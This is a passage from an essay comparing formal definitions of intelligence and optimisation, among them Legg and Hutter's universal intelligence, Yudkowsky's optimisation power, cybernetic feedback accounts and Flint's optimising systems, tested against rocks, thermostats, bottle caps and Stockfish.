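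Their general result covers every policy that a computer can carry out. For any such policy, some choice of weights brings its score as close as we like to the maximum possible under those weights. Leike and Hutter themselves give "do nothing" as an example. The opposite is also true for AIXI. If we build AIXI for one reference machine, we can find another on which it scores almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. These results assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and signals, and that the value of a policy discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. (The proofs also use a slightly wider class of environments than the original definition does.)

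A bad choice of machine can also make the agent itself perform badly, because AIXI uses the weights to decide what to expect. If the weights make it very likely that departing from a certain policy will lead to zero reward forever, AIXI will follow that policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and it will never discover that the prediction was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, confirms that a badly chosen weighting can stop AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour, and adds that extra exploration helps. Even with that change to the agent, a tester would still have to decide which machine to score it on.

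We can't easily dismiss these machines as contrived. Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main proofs "unnatural", but they don't know of a good account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines simulate each other, but that approach has no stable solution. We could require that only a short program be needed to translate to and from some ordinary machine, but then we would have to choose the ordinary machine. This requirement would also let in some troublesome machines. For example, a machine that keeps AIXI on a given policy until AIXI's expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

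### Environments that punish

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, found a restriction on the reference machine that deals with the rock. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, with negative rewards acting as punishments. Every environment then has a twin with the sign of every reward reversed. In the twin of chess, for example, winning brings a punishment equal to the reward it would bring in the ordinary game. The restriction is that the reference machine must give an environment and its twin the same complexity.

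Given a suitable way of encoding the signals, we can build such a machine from any general-purpose machine by making every program start with a marker that determines whether its rewards are reversed. Each program then has a counterpart of the same length that gives the opposite rewards.

On a machine like this, any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards has a universal intelligence of exactly zero. It behaves the same way in an environment and its twin, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. The gains and losses cancel because the two environments are equally complex and therefore have equal weight. The proof requires that the negative of each possible reward is also a possible reward, that the environments are computable, and that every agent's expected total reward in each environment exists and lies between −1 and 1.

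The rock ignores rewards, so it scores zero under every symmetric machine. This is true even if the machine gives enormous weight to an environment that rewards agents for doing nothing, because it gives equal weight to a twin environment that punishes them for it. The choice of machine still affects the scores of agents that respond to reward.

A thermostat also scores zero. It responds to temperature, but it would keep heating the room even if warmth began to be penalized. The chess engine Stockfish scores zero for the same reason. It analyzes the position and searches for a win because its developers built it to, and it would keep winning even if every win were heavily penalized. A person who kept losing money by winning would eventually start to lose on purpose.

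Agents that reliably collect punishments get negative scores. Alexander and Hutter discuss whether to ignore the minus sign, since someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test presumably knows the answers. They regard both versions as equally valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the unsigned score measuring the ability to push rewards to either extreme. Stockfish would still score zero if the sign were ignored.

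They are also surprisingly relaxed about the choice of reference machine. They suggest that if we choose one on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs, we get a measure of chess intelligence. That could be useful, but Stockfish would score well only if we also dropped the symmetry requirement.

### A version that computers can run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating K by generating programs at random and using each one as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the test needs no separate weights. The programs were written in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for producing random output. They discarded programs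 that ran too long in any cycle, didn't read the agent's actions, or didn't write output.

They also reversed the sign of the rewards at random, so that a random agent would average zero. This was ten years before Alexander and Hutter's proof. A rock would also average zero on the test, because it would do the same thing whichever sign the rewards had.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, running all but the slowest on 10,000 sampled programs per test. The simplest acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The most sophisticated was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the expected order: random, Freq, the three Q-learners from plainest to most refined, and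 MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its complex model of the world took longer to learn.

The results stayed much the same after changes to the number of symbols or the order in which the programs output observations and rewards. This is encouraging, but these were small changes to the only reference machine tested. Putting six learning algorithms in a sensible order is also a fairly easy test for a measure that should apply to everything from flies to people.

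Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared humans with a simple Q-learner in small, randomly generated environments, and the humans did no better. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had the kind of random patterns that suit algorithms. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score very highly on their measure, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. A mediocre human score on a scale of general intelligence could mean that people are less general than they think, or that the scale covers the wrong environments.

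### Are simple environments really likelier?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but object to weighting those environments by simplicity. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers may prefer simple models because they need less computation and can predict new data better, but these reasons don't imply that the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski think that science suggests a mixture of simplicity and complexity, since organic molecules combine to form mammals and binary chips connect to form the internet.

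Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once we have chosen a reference machine, though that choice brings back some of the vagueness. And any weights over infinitely many environments must be very small for almost all of them. Only finitely many environments have a complexity K below any given number, so the weights must become tiny as K grows. But they don't have to be 2^(−K). We could give the most weight to environments with a complexity of around a thousand bits, and less to simpler and more complex ones. So the objection seems right about the particular weights, even if a sum like this needs some weighting.

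*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better on Earth than AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, while Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Those failures lower the driving system's universal intelligence, although they don't matter to its passengers. Legg and Veness considered using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that problems would appear in the test about as often as they do in life. They judged it much harder to develop and started with a simple one.

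Dominitz and Manski also discuss two ways to compare choices without weights. Under maximin, the best choice is the one whose worst possible result is highest. Under minimax regret, it is the one whose largest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. In the toy example, the learner beats the thermostat under both rules. The learner's worst result is 0.8, compared with 0 for the thermostat. If a perfect score is possible in all three environments, the learner's largest shortfall is 0.2, compared with 1 for the thermostat.

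Neither method can rank agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others reward only agents that begin with one particular long sequence of actions. For every agent, there is some such sequence that it is almost certain to miss, so its largest possible shortfall is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. A tester therefore has to weight the environments or leave some out. Dominitz and Manski would leave some out. They see intelligence largely as the ability to work out which possibilities are realistic, and they concede that "realistic" is hard to define.

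### How the four systems score

The rock and the bottle cap get the same score on every version of the measure. Neither has a sensor or chooses between actions, so in Legg and Hutter's framework they are the same policy. The cap keeps the drink in through its shape and material, which the framework doesn't count as actions. Their score is zero on the symmetric measure and positive on the original one, though low on any reasonable reference machine.

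The thermostat does better on the original measure in environments where its one rule happens to work, but it can't adapt when the rule stops working. This inability to adapt is one reason to give the thermostat a low score, and the reply from degrees needed such a reason.

By Legg and Hutter's reasoning about Deep Blue, Stockfish belongs below the table learner on the original measure. It may also belong below the thermostat, because an environment that rewards a one-line rule can have a much shorter program than chess. On the symmetric measure, all four systems tie at zero. That tie is defensible if "intelligence" means the ability to learn what any environment rewards. But most people would say that Stockfish has something the rock lacks, and breadth can't account for the difference.

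## Second reply: the outcome must be improbable

The second reply is that achieving a goal counts only to the extent that the outcome was improbable to begin with. Someone who picked legal chess moves at random would almost never beat a strong player, but Stockfish almost always does. A rock, by contrast, is very likely to lie where it lay yesterday. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this improbability in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and a day later he used it to define intelligence.

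### Counting bits

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline, which gives each outcome the probability it would have if nothing were optimising. In the simplest case the outcomes are all equally likely, and we can just count them. We then take the outcome that actually happened and work out what share of the possibilities rank at least as high. Yudkowsky converts this share into bits:

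optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Each halving of the share adds one bit. He uses a logarithm because the shares can be extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Suppose a room whose heating switched on and off at random would be equally likely to end up in any of 16 one-degree bands, from 10 °C to 26 °C. The householder likes the band from 20 °C to 21 °C best, and the thermostat keeps the room there. One outcome in 16 is at least this good, so the thermostat scores 4 bits. If it kept the room in the householder's second-favourite band, two outcomes in 16 would be at least as good, and it would score 3 bits. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The calculation uses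 only the order in which the householder ranks the outcomes, so it makes no difference whether the householder would mind 19 °C a little or a lot.

Scores for independent outcomes add up, so if the nights are independent, a thermostat that holds its band every night for a year scores 365 × 4 = 1,460 bits. One reader of the post found this odd, because a robot would seem to get more powerful each time it solved the same puzzle. The reader suggested using the average score per attempt, which keeps the thermostat at 4 bits however long it runs and also allows for luck. This seems sensible, and the scores below are all for a single attempt.

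A high score can be evidence against an optimiser, as another reader pointed out. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see an outcome worth 10. Chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 attempts, but an optimiser would have done much better.

### Dividing by resources and requiring breadth

Bits alone don't amount to intelligence. An early comment on the post asked how intelligence differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. A later comment imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He could then bring about far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

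Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in some arbitrary domain. In his second post, he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Efficiency is the number of bits divided by the resources used or, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, by the amount of optimisation that people had already put into the system. If two chess programs beat the same opponent and one needs ten times as much computation, it gets a tenth of the score. Yudkowsky considered natural selection unbelievably stupid by human standards. It works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is inefficient because it took millions of actual experiments.

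Under the cross-domain condition, specialists count as less intelligent. No bee or beaver builds both hives and dams, but a human who has watched them can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also classed Deep Blue as a specialist. If Kasparov had been free to win their match by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this.

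With these additions, the definition comes close to Legg and Hutter's. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called theirs the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, and they too divided by resources. The economist Robin Hanson thought the division made little sense. He preferred to ask how a system's output on a task changes with each input, which is how economists study production. He also doubted that anyone could easily combine different inputs without market prices.

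Dividing optimisation power by resources used doesn't exclude trivial systems either. A bottle cap uses no energy or computation while it holds the drink in, so if it has any optimisation power, its efficiency is infinite. We could count its designers' work as a resource, but then we would also have to count the work of Stockfish's developers, which was much greater. Requiring breadth would exclude the cap, but it would also exclude Stockfish, as in the previous section. If improbability is to separate the two, it has to be by the number of bits alone, without dividing by resources.

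### Zero bits or 10²⁵

The rock's score in bits depends on the baseline. If the rock was certain to stay put, the share of outcomes at least as good as staying put is 1, and the rock scores 0, as a defender of the definition wants.

But we could instead treat every arrangement of the rock's atoms as equally likely. A one-kilogram rock contains more than 10²⁵ atoms. Even if each atom could only be in or out of place, keeping them all in place would score more than 10²⁵ bits. The earlier example, in which a system can stay or move in each of four minutes, gives a less extreme baseline. If all sixteen histories are equally likely, the rock scores 4 bits for staying still, the same as the thermostat. Any other history also scores 4 bits if we choose the system's goal afterwards. The improbability condition therefore defeats the rock argument only if the rock's behaviour is already likely under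 the baseline we choose.

Yudkowsky's description allows more than one baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions random selection from the space of outcomes, but also the probabilities "in the absence of optimization". A summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* instead uses how improbable the goal would be if this particular process were not present. These baselines can give very different scores. If the room would have an even chance of staying in its band on a mild night with no thermostat, the thermostat scores 1 bit instead of 4. In a hard frost the chance might be one in a thousand, and the same thermostat would score about 10 bits. The absence baseline is absurd for the rock. If somebody takes the rock away, it can't be where it was, so the chance of it staying put is 0 and its score for doing so is infinite.

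Even if all outcomes count equally, someone has to decide which outcomes to include. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the example of compressing the human genome by searching for a very short program that prints it. The search is about equally hard whether it covers all programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten, since nobody would start with the long ones. But if all the programs count as equally likely, the larger space makes the same discovery score about 72 billion bits higher.

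Another reader compared two tasks that both require an output of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, although composing a song is much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. For someone who could only submit random guesses, it would be harder than the second. This defends the arithmetic, but it also means that the number of bits doesn't measure how difficult a task was for the system that did it.

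The score can also be far too low. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip can score at most about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails anyway. The score stays the same if the AI vaporises the coin and then surrounds the sun with solar collectors to power endless checks that the coin is really gone. Anyone who used bits to judge how dangerous this AI is would badly underrate the danger. They would need to measure its effects on everything else as well as on the coin.

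### Bottle caps and livers

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan criticised definitions on which a system optimises something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. He argued that even with a sensible baseline, such definitions count some things as optimisers that aren't. Filan wanted a definition that developers could apply to an algorithm before running it, because a program they had trained might be optimising for something they hadn't intended.

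Filan's first counterexample, which he credited to Abram Demski, was a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and if it were missing, loose or full of holes, the water would probably spill or evaporate. If an open bottle in a rucksack would keep its contents one time in a thousand, the cap scores about 10 bits, which is more than the thermostat scored against random switching. But Filan held that the cap isn't optimising anything, because it is a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it to keep water in. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors later used the example to argue that the inside of a system matters.

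Filan admitted that this case was not fully compelling against Yudkowsky, who also requires that there be no simpler description that leaves out goals. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is such a description. (The fourth reply builds on this condition.) Filan therefore added the case of his own liver, whose mechanical description is long and complicated. If it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the definition, then, his liver is optimising his bank balance almost perfectly. Filan thought it more accurate to say that the liver breaks down waste products and makes proteins and substances needed for digestion.

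One reader tried to rescue the definition by weakening it. The reader suggested that the cap and the liver are both products of optimisers, so perhaps making a big difference to something shows only that a system is "downstream" of an optimiser for that thing. Filan replied that the Earth's crust makes a big difference to the number of Holiday Inns, but nothing that optimises for Holiday Inns produced the crust. The reader then added that the optimiser must have caused the system to exist. This rules out the crust, and also the liver, since natural selection produced livers but has never aimed at bank balances. But the test now depends on the system's history as well as the difference it makes, and anyone applying it must already have identified the optimiser in that history by other means.

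Filan's objection seems right. The liver does affect the bank balance, and bits measure that effect correctly, but affecting something is different from aiming at it.

### When a backup would have acted

Filan later realised that the same definitions can also leave out genuine optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapted a thought experiment from moral philosophy. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so she seems responsible for the killing even though she couldn't have avoided it.

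In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing really bad moves. Filan's side would be *more* likely to win without him, so the definition implies that he is optimising to lose.

The score can go badly wrong. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Shin would win 99% of the time. A win by Filan then scores less than 0.02 bits, because his side was almost certain to win anyway. If he loses, he scores 6.6 bits for the goal of losing. The same problem arises with things that have no mind. Suppose two thermostats are connected to a boiler so that either can turn it on. If we remove one, the other keeps the room at the same temperature, so each scores almost nothing even though it does its job perfectly well.

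Yudkowsky can partly avoid this problem, because he asks how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisation processes at all. Shin would then be absent too, so a win would be unlikely again. But the resulting score reflects everything that contributed to the win, and we would still need a way to work out Filan's share.

A reply to Filan questioned whether he had chosen the right goal. If he only wanted his side to win, playing on instead of letting Shin play was a mistake, and a low score is fair. If he wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, he may have done very well. The reply acknowledged that we could explain away any behaviour this way, and suggested allowing only goals that are simple to describe.

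That still leaves agents who are mistaken about their situation, as Filan was about Shin. The reply gives the example of a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. If we look only at the results, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, we have to consider the other situations she could have been in, given her evidence, and in most of those the button does create paintings. We must then decide how likely each situation is. Using the same probabilities for every agent will make those who started with different beliefs look foolish, but to use each agent's own beliefs, we first have to find out what they are. The measure therefore requires some knowledge of what is going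 on inside the agent, although it was supposed to need only outcomes.

### Attempts to repair the baseline

*Measuring Optimization Power* did not settle how to measure optimisation. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion from 2012, someone asked whether there was a fully defined measure that people agreed on. One participant dismissed Yudkowsky's measure as having little practical use and preferred Legg's AIQ test. The LessWrong author mattmacdermott was still comparing proposals in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). He hoped someone could make the vague idea of optimisation precise, as Claude Shannon had done for information by showing how to measure it in bits.

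The most common worry about these measures is that probabilities describe what an observer knows, while optimisation should be a fact about the world. Someone who knew everything about a system would never be surprised by it, so it might seem that nothing would count as an optimiser for them. A defender answered with the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce this score, because the score depends on how likely the room was to be tidy without it. Learning more about the room could even raise the score, by making us more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. We can also replace the imagined comparison with an experiment by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once.

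This seems a good answer to the worry about observers. But the experiment uses the absence baseline, so a bottle cap passes it easily. We can put a cap on one bottle, leave another open, knock both over and measure the puddles.

Critics also object that the score depends as much on the surroundings as on the system. If one button creates the best possible world and the button next to it dispenses a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Somebody who is perfectly happy watching television at home could get an enormous score for sitting on the sofa. Picking up a bottle of water is trivial if it's within reach, but very hard if one has to build it out of scattered atoms.

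One solution is to use a baseline that reflects the circumstances. Getting a taco is much less likely in the desert than in Berkeley, so it should score more there. The critic who raised the complaint accepted that this might work but thought it hid the real difficulty. To set the baseline, we have to know how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

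A more radical proposal replaces probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, and counts a system as being optimised when its complexity falls. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water because its molecules form a regular pattern, and this is true whatever anyone knows about the ice. As it stands, the proposal would therefore imply that a pond optimises itself by freezing, though the person who suggested it was still working out the mathematics.

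### Accepting very weak optimisers

Some researchers are willing to accept conclusions like the one about the pond. In *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail research group acknowledges that optimising systems have no accepted formal definition and that people tend to rely on knowing one when they see it. The group wants a better definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI would come from its ability to strongly optimise its surroundings.

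For Dovetail, the difficulty is that many simple physical systems have *attractors*, states that the system moves towards from a range of starting points. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Most attempts to define optimisation count this as optimisation, although nobody finds it impressive. Dovetail chooses to "bite this bullet" and call such systems optimisers, but it is mainly interested in the optimisers that we call agents. It doesn't regard invented goals as a serious threat, though it says a good definition should explain what is wrong with them.

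This is the reply from degrees again, and it works better here than it did for the rock. Counting a marble as a very weak optimiser does no harm if the measure gives stronger ones a much higher score. But Dovetail doesn't accept the bottle cap in the same way. It lists the cap as a difficult case because adding one drastically limits where the water can go, and says that most people wouldn't call either the cap or a capped bottle sitting still an optimiser. Dovetail therefore needs a way to distinguish the marble, which moves to the bottom from many places, from the water, which just can't get out. The next section examines a definition from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) that is meant to resolve Filan's cases.

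### How the four systems score

The verdict on the four systems depends on whether we compare each one with having no system at all or with the same system acting at random. The table uses the numbers above for the thermostat and the cap. For Stockfish, it assumes that random moves would beat the same opponent once in a billion games.

| System and goal | Compared with its absence | Compared with acting at random |
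|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: keep the room in its band | 1 to 10 bits, depending on the weather | 4 bits |
| Rock: stay where it is | Infinite | 0 bits |
| Bottle cap: keep the drink in | About 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Stockfish: win the game | Infinite, since its side would lose on time | About 30 bits |

The absence baseline doesn't distinguish Stockfish from the rock, and it often ranks the cap above the thermostat. The random-action baseline works much better. The rock and the cap have no actions to randomise, so they do exactly as well as they would at random and score 0. The thermostat scores a few bits and Stockfish scores many more. Most people would expect this ranking, which a measure of breadth couldn't produce.

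This result depends on what we count as a system's actions. We could say that a cap "acts" by being solid, and compare it with a random arrangement of the same plastic, which would leak. The random-action baseline also doesn't resolve the other counterexamples. A liver that acted at random would still ruin Filan's finances, and if he played Go at random, Shin would still step in and win.

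## Third reply: the system must return to its goal after a disturbance

A thermostat turns the boiler on when a draught cools the room, but a rock pushed along a beach stays where it stops. Some researchers therefore say that a system pursues a goal only if it returns to that goal after a disturbance. This idea is much older than the current debate about AI, and its defenders have struggled from the start to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls, which also return to their resting point after a push.

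### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the feedback account of purpose to this work. Wiener and Bigelow set out the account with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which classified behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs. They wanted to restore the concept of purpose, which had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one.

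They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else. They denied that all machines have purposes in this sense. Designers make roulette wheels specifically to have none. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position. Hitting a target is not part of how a gun works, since people can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, has a purpose of its own.

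The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means its current error controls what it does next and the correction reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought all purposeful behaviour arguably needs signals from the goal at some point, but not necessarily throughout. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast to correct itself, so it has to aim before it starts. Continuous feedback can also go wrong. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, until the water spills.

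### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked almost every term in this account. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a static object would then show behaviour whenever other things moved around it. A rock would be behaving as the tide came in. He also objected that they hadn't defined "correlation", which ordinarily means that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, even a roulette ball reaches a definite correlation with the wheel when it drops into a pocket. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without implicitly relying on human purposes.

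Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In one example from their reply, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. They also complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose himself. He then gave one based on beliefs and desires, including ones that people have never thought about. On this account, when a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had given it no thought.

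The car example answers Taylor's doubt about inanimate goals well. If the man dodges and the car swerves after him, we have evidence about where the car is heading, whether or not a person is steering. The example does less to repair the definition, because the words "one can interpret it" still let the interpreter choose the goal, limited only by the requirement of feedback.

### Nagel and the marble in the bowl

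The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a more careful version. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel looked for two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Bedau's example is the water content of mammals' blood, which is about 90%. After an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level returns to about 90%.

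A marble in a bowl shows both signs. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if someone flicks it away, it comes back. A pendulum coming to rest does the same. Nagel admitted that if these signs were enough, the label "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous.

His repair was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that the laws of nature must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the others. If a pendulum's bob has mass *m* and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the strength of gravity, so the displacement fixes the restoring force. But no law of nature requires a boiler to be on when a room is at 17 °C. The wiring causes this, and swapping the wires would reverse it.

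Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with two metal balls on a spinning shaft. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam. If the governor is not connected to the engine, the balls can be any distance apart at any engine speed.

Bedau found counterexamples to several readings of this condition. If a system merely needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob hung above a magnet qualifies. If the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other, the kidneys and muscles fail the condition, because their job is to balance disturbances. Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system brings about through its structure. Bedau answered that a bowl's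 structure also brings a displaced marble back, because the marble would not return if someone sliced off the bowl's sides.

Bedau's objection seems right, since the marble depends on the shape of the bowl just as the boiler depends on its wiring. Relying on laws of nature also creates a problem. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that Nagel meant the *known* laws and was content with that. Discovering a new law could then make a goal-directed system count as an ordinary one, even though the system had not changed. Nagel knew that such classifications change. People once thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were heading for their natural places.

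The 1943 paper may offer a better way to exclude the marble. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object supplies the energy itself instead of getting it from the immediate input. The marble rolls back on energy it got from the push up the side, whereas a heating system responds to a draught by burning its own fuel. The condition also excludes Bedau's magnetic pendulum, but it wrongly admits a candle flame, which straightens up after leaning over in a draught and runs on the candle's own wax.

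### Disturbing a variable to see whether anything resists

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed to explain human and animal behaviour, includes an experimental test for feedback control. The tester picks a variable that the system might be controlling and works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing resisted. If the variable changes much less than that, the tester looks for whatever is cancelling the disturbance. Finally, the tester stops the system from sensing the variable, which should make the control fail.

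Suppose a thermostat is keeping a room at 20 °C on a cold night, and the tester opens a window. The room would cool by 8 degrees in an hour with the boiler disconnected, but it cools by only 1 degree with the thermostat working, because the boiler runs for much longer than usual. The heating has cancelled seven-eighths of the disturbance. If the tester then seals the thermostat in an insulated box, it stops responding to the window, so it must have been sensing the temperature.

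The test can also correct a wrong guess about the goal. McCarthy's candle keeps the thermostat warm while the room gets cold, so the thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor, and controls the room's temperature only while the two match. The test also rules out the guess that the thermostat's goal is to run the boiler for three hours a night, because on a mild night the boiler runs for less time and the thermostat doesn't make up the difference.

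Suppose the tester suspects that the rock is controlling its position and pushes it 30 cm along the beach. If nothing restores its position, the rock should stay where it was pushed, and it does. Friction resisted the push, but it would equally resist a push back.

This test handles some cases that the measure of optimisation power could not. If someone takes money out of Daniel Filan's bank account, his liver does nothing about it, but if his blood sugar rises, his liver starts to store sugar. The test therefore gives the answer he wanted, that his liver isn't optimising his bank balance. Two thermostats on one boiler also both pass, because each responds when someone opens a window.

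The marble is a harder case because the result depends on whether the tester's prediction takes the bowl into account. If it does, the marble moves as predicted and shows no sign of control. If it doesn't, something seems to be bringing the marble back. The last step rules out control, because neither the marble nor the bowl has a sense to block. But a tester who relies on that step is no longer judging the system purely by its behaviour.

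### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's definition doesn't require a sensor, or even a division between an agent and its environment. In *The ground of optimization*, he considers everything involved as one physical system and asks how it changes over time. The definition uses four concepts:

- The *configuration space* contains all the possible arrangements of the system.
- The *target configuration set* contains the arrangements that the system tends towards.
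- The *basin of attraction* contains the arrangements from which it tends towards the target set. The basin must be larger than the target set.
- *Perturbations* are disturbances to the arrangement along the way. An optimising system still heads for the same target set after them.

Flint's first example is a computer calculating the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess, *x*, and tries to minimise (*x*² − 2)², which has a slope of 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At each step, it multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the guess. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004. The guesses continue towards 1.414. If somebody changes the stored guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (The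 basin is smaller than Flint suggests, though. He writes that the first guess can be any number, but −1 leads to −1.414, 0 leads nowhere, and from 23 the guesses get further and further away.)

He also proposes ways to compare optimising systems. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing where it ends up. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system. *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it optimises.

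Flint counts a team of builders, together with their materials, food and plans, as an optimising system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A tree also qualifies, since it can grow back even after someone cuts it down at the base. But unlike the builders and the house, the tree can't be divided into a part that builds and a part that is built. The tree is also hard to retarget. To give it leaves of a different shape, we would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once, whereas changing a few of a robot's memory cells could make it put a vase in a different place.

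Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system. It rolls back to the bottom after a shove, but not if someone blocks its way or turns it into a cube. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust, so Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. He excludes a satellite in orbit, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

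Flint also excludes the bottle cap, because if the basin consists of the arrangements with the water inside the bottle, the target set is no smaller than the basin. One critic suggested including water outside the bottle in the basin, but an ordinary cap would still fail because spilled water doesn't come back, though a special cap that let molecules in but not out would pass. Flint excludes a rock on a beach too, because its molecules stay together but don't move into place from a wide range of arrangements. This gives Dovetail the distinction it needed between the marble and the water in a capped bottle.

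Flint is less helpful about the liver. He thinks asking whether the liver is an optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". Filan replied that his liver clearly optimises some things. He had asked only whether it optimises his income, and Flint didn't address that question.

### Rocks that even out their temperature

A reviewer of Flint's essay observed that an optimising system is close to what mathematicians already call a system with an attractor. The reviewer also considered the requirement about disturbances redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction only gives it a new starting point, and the definition already covers every starting point in the basin.

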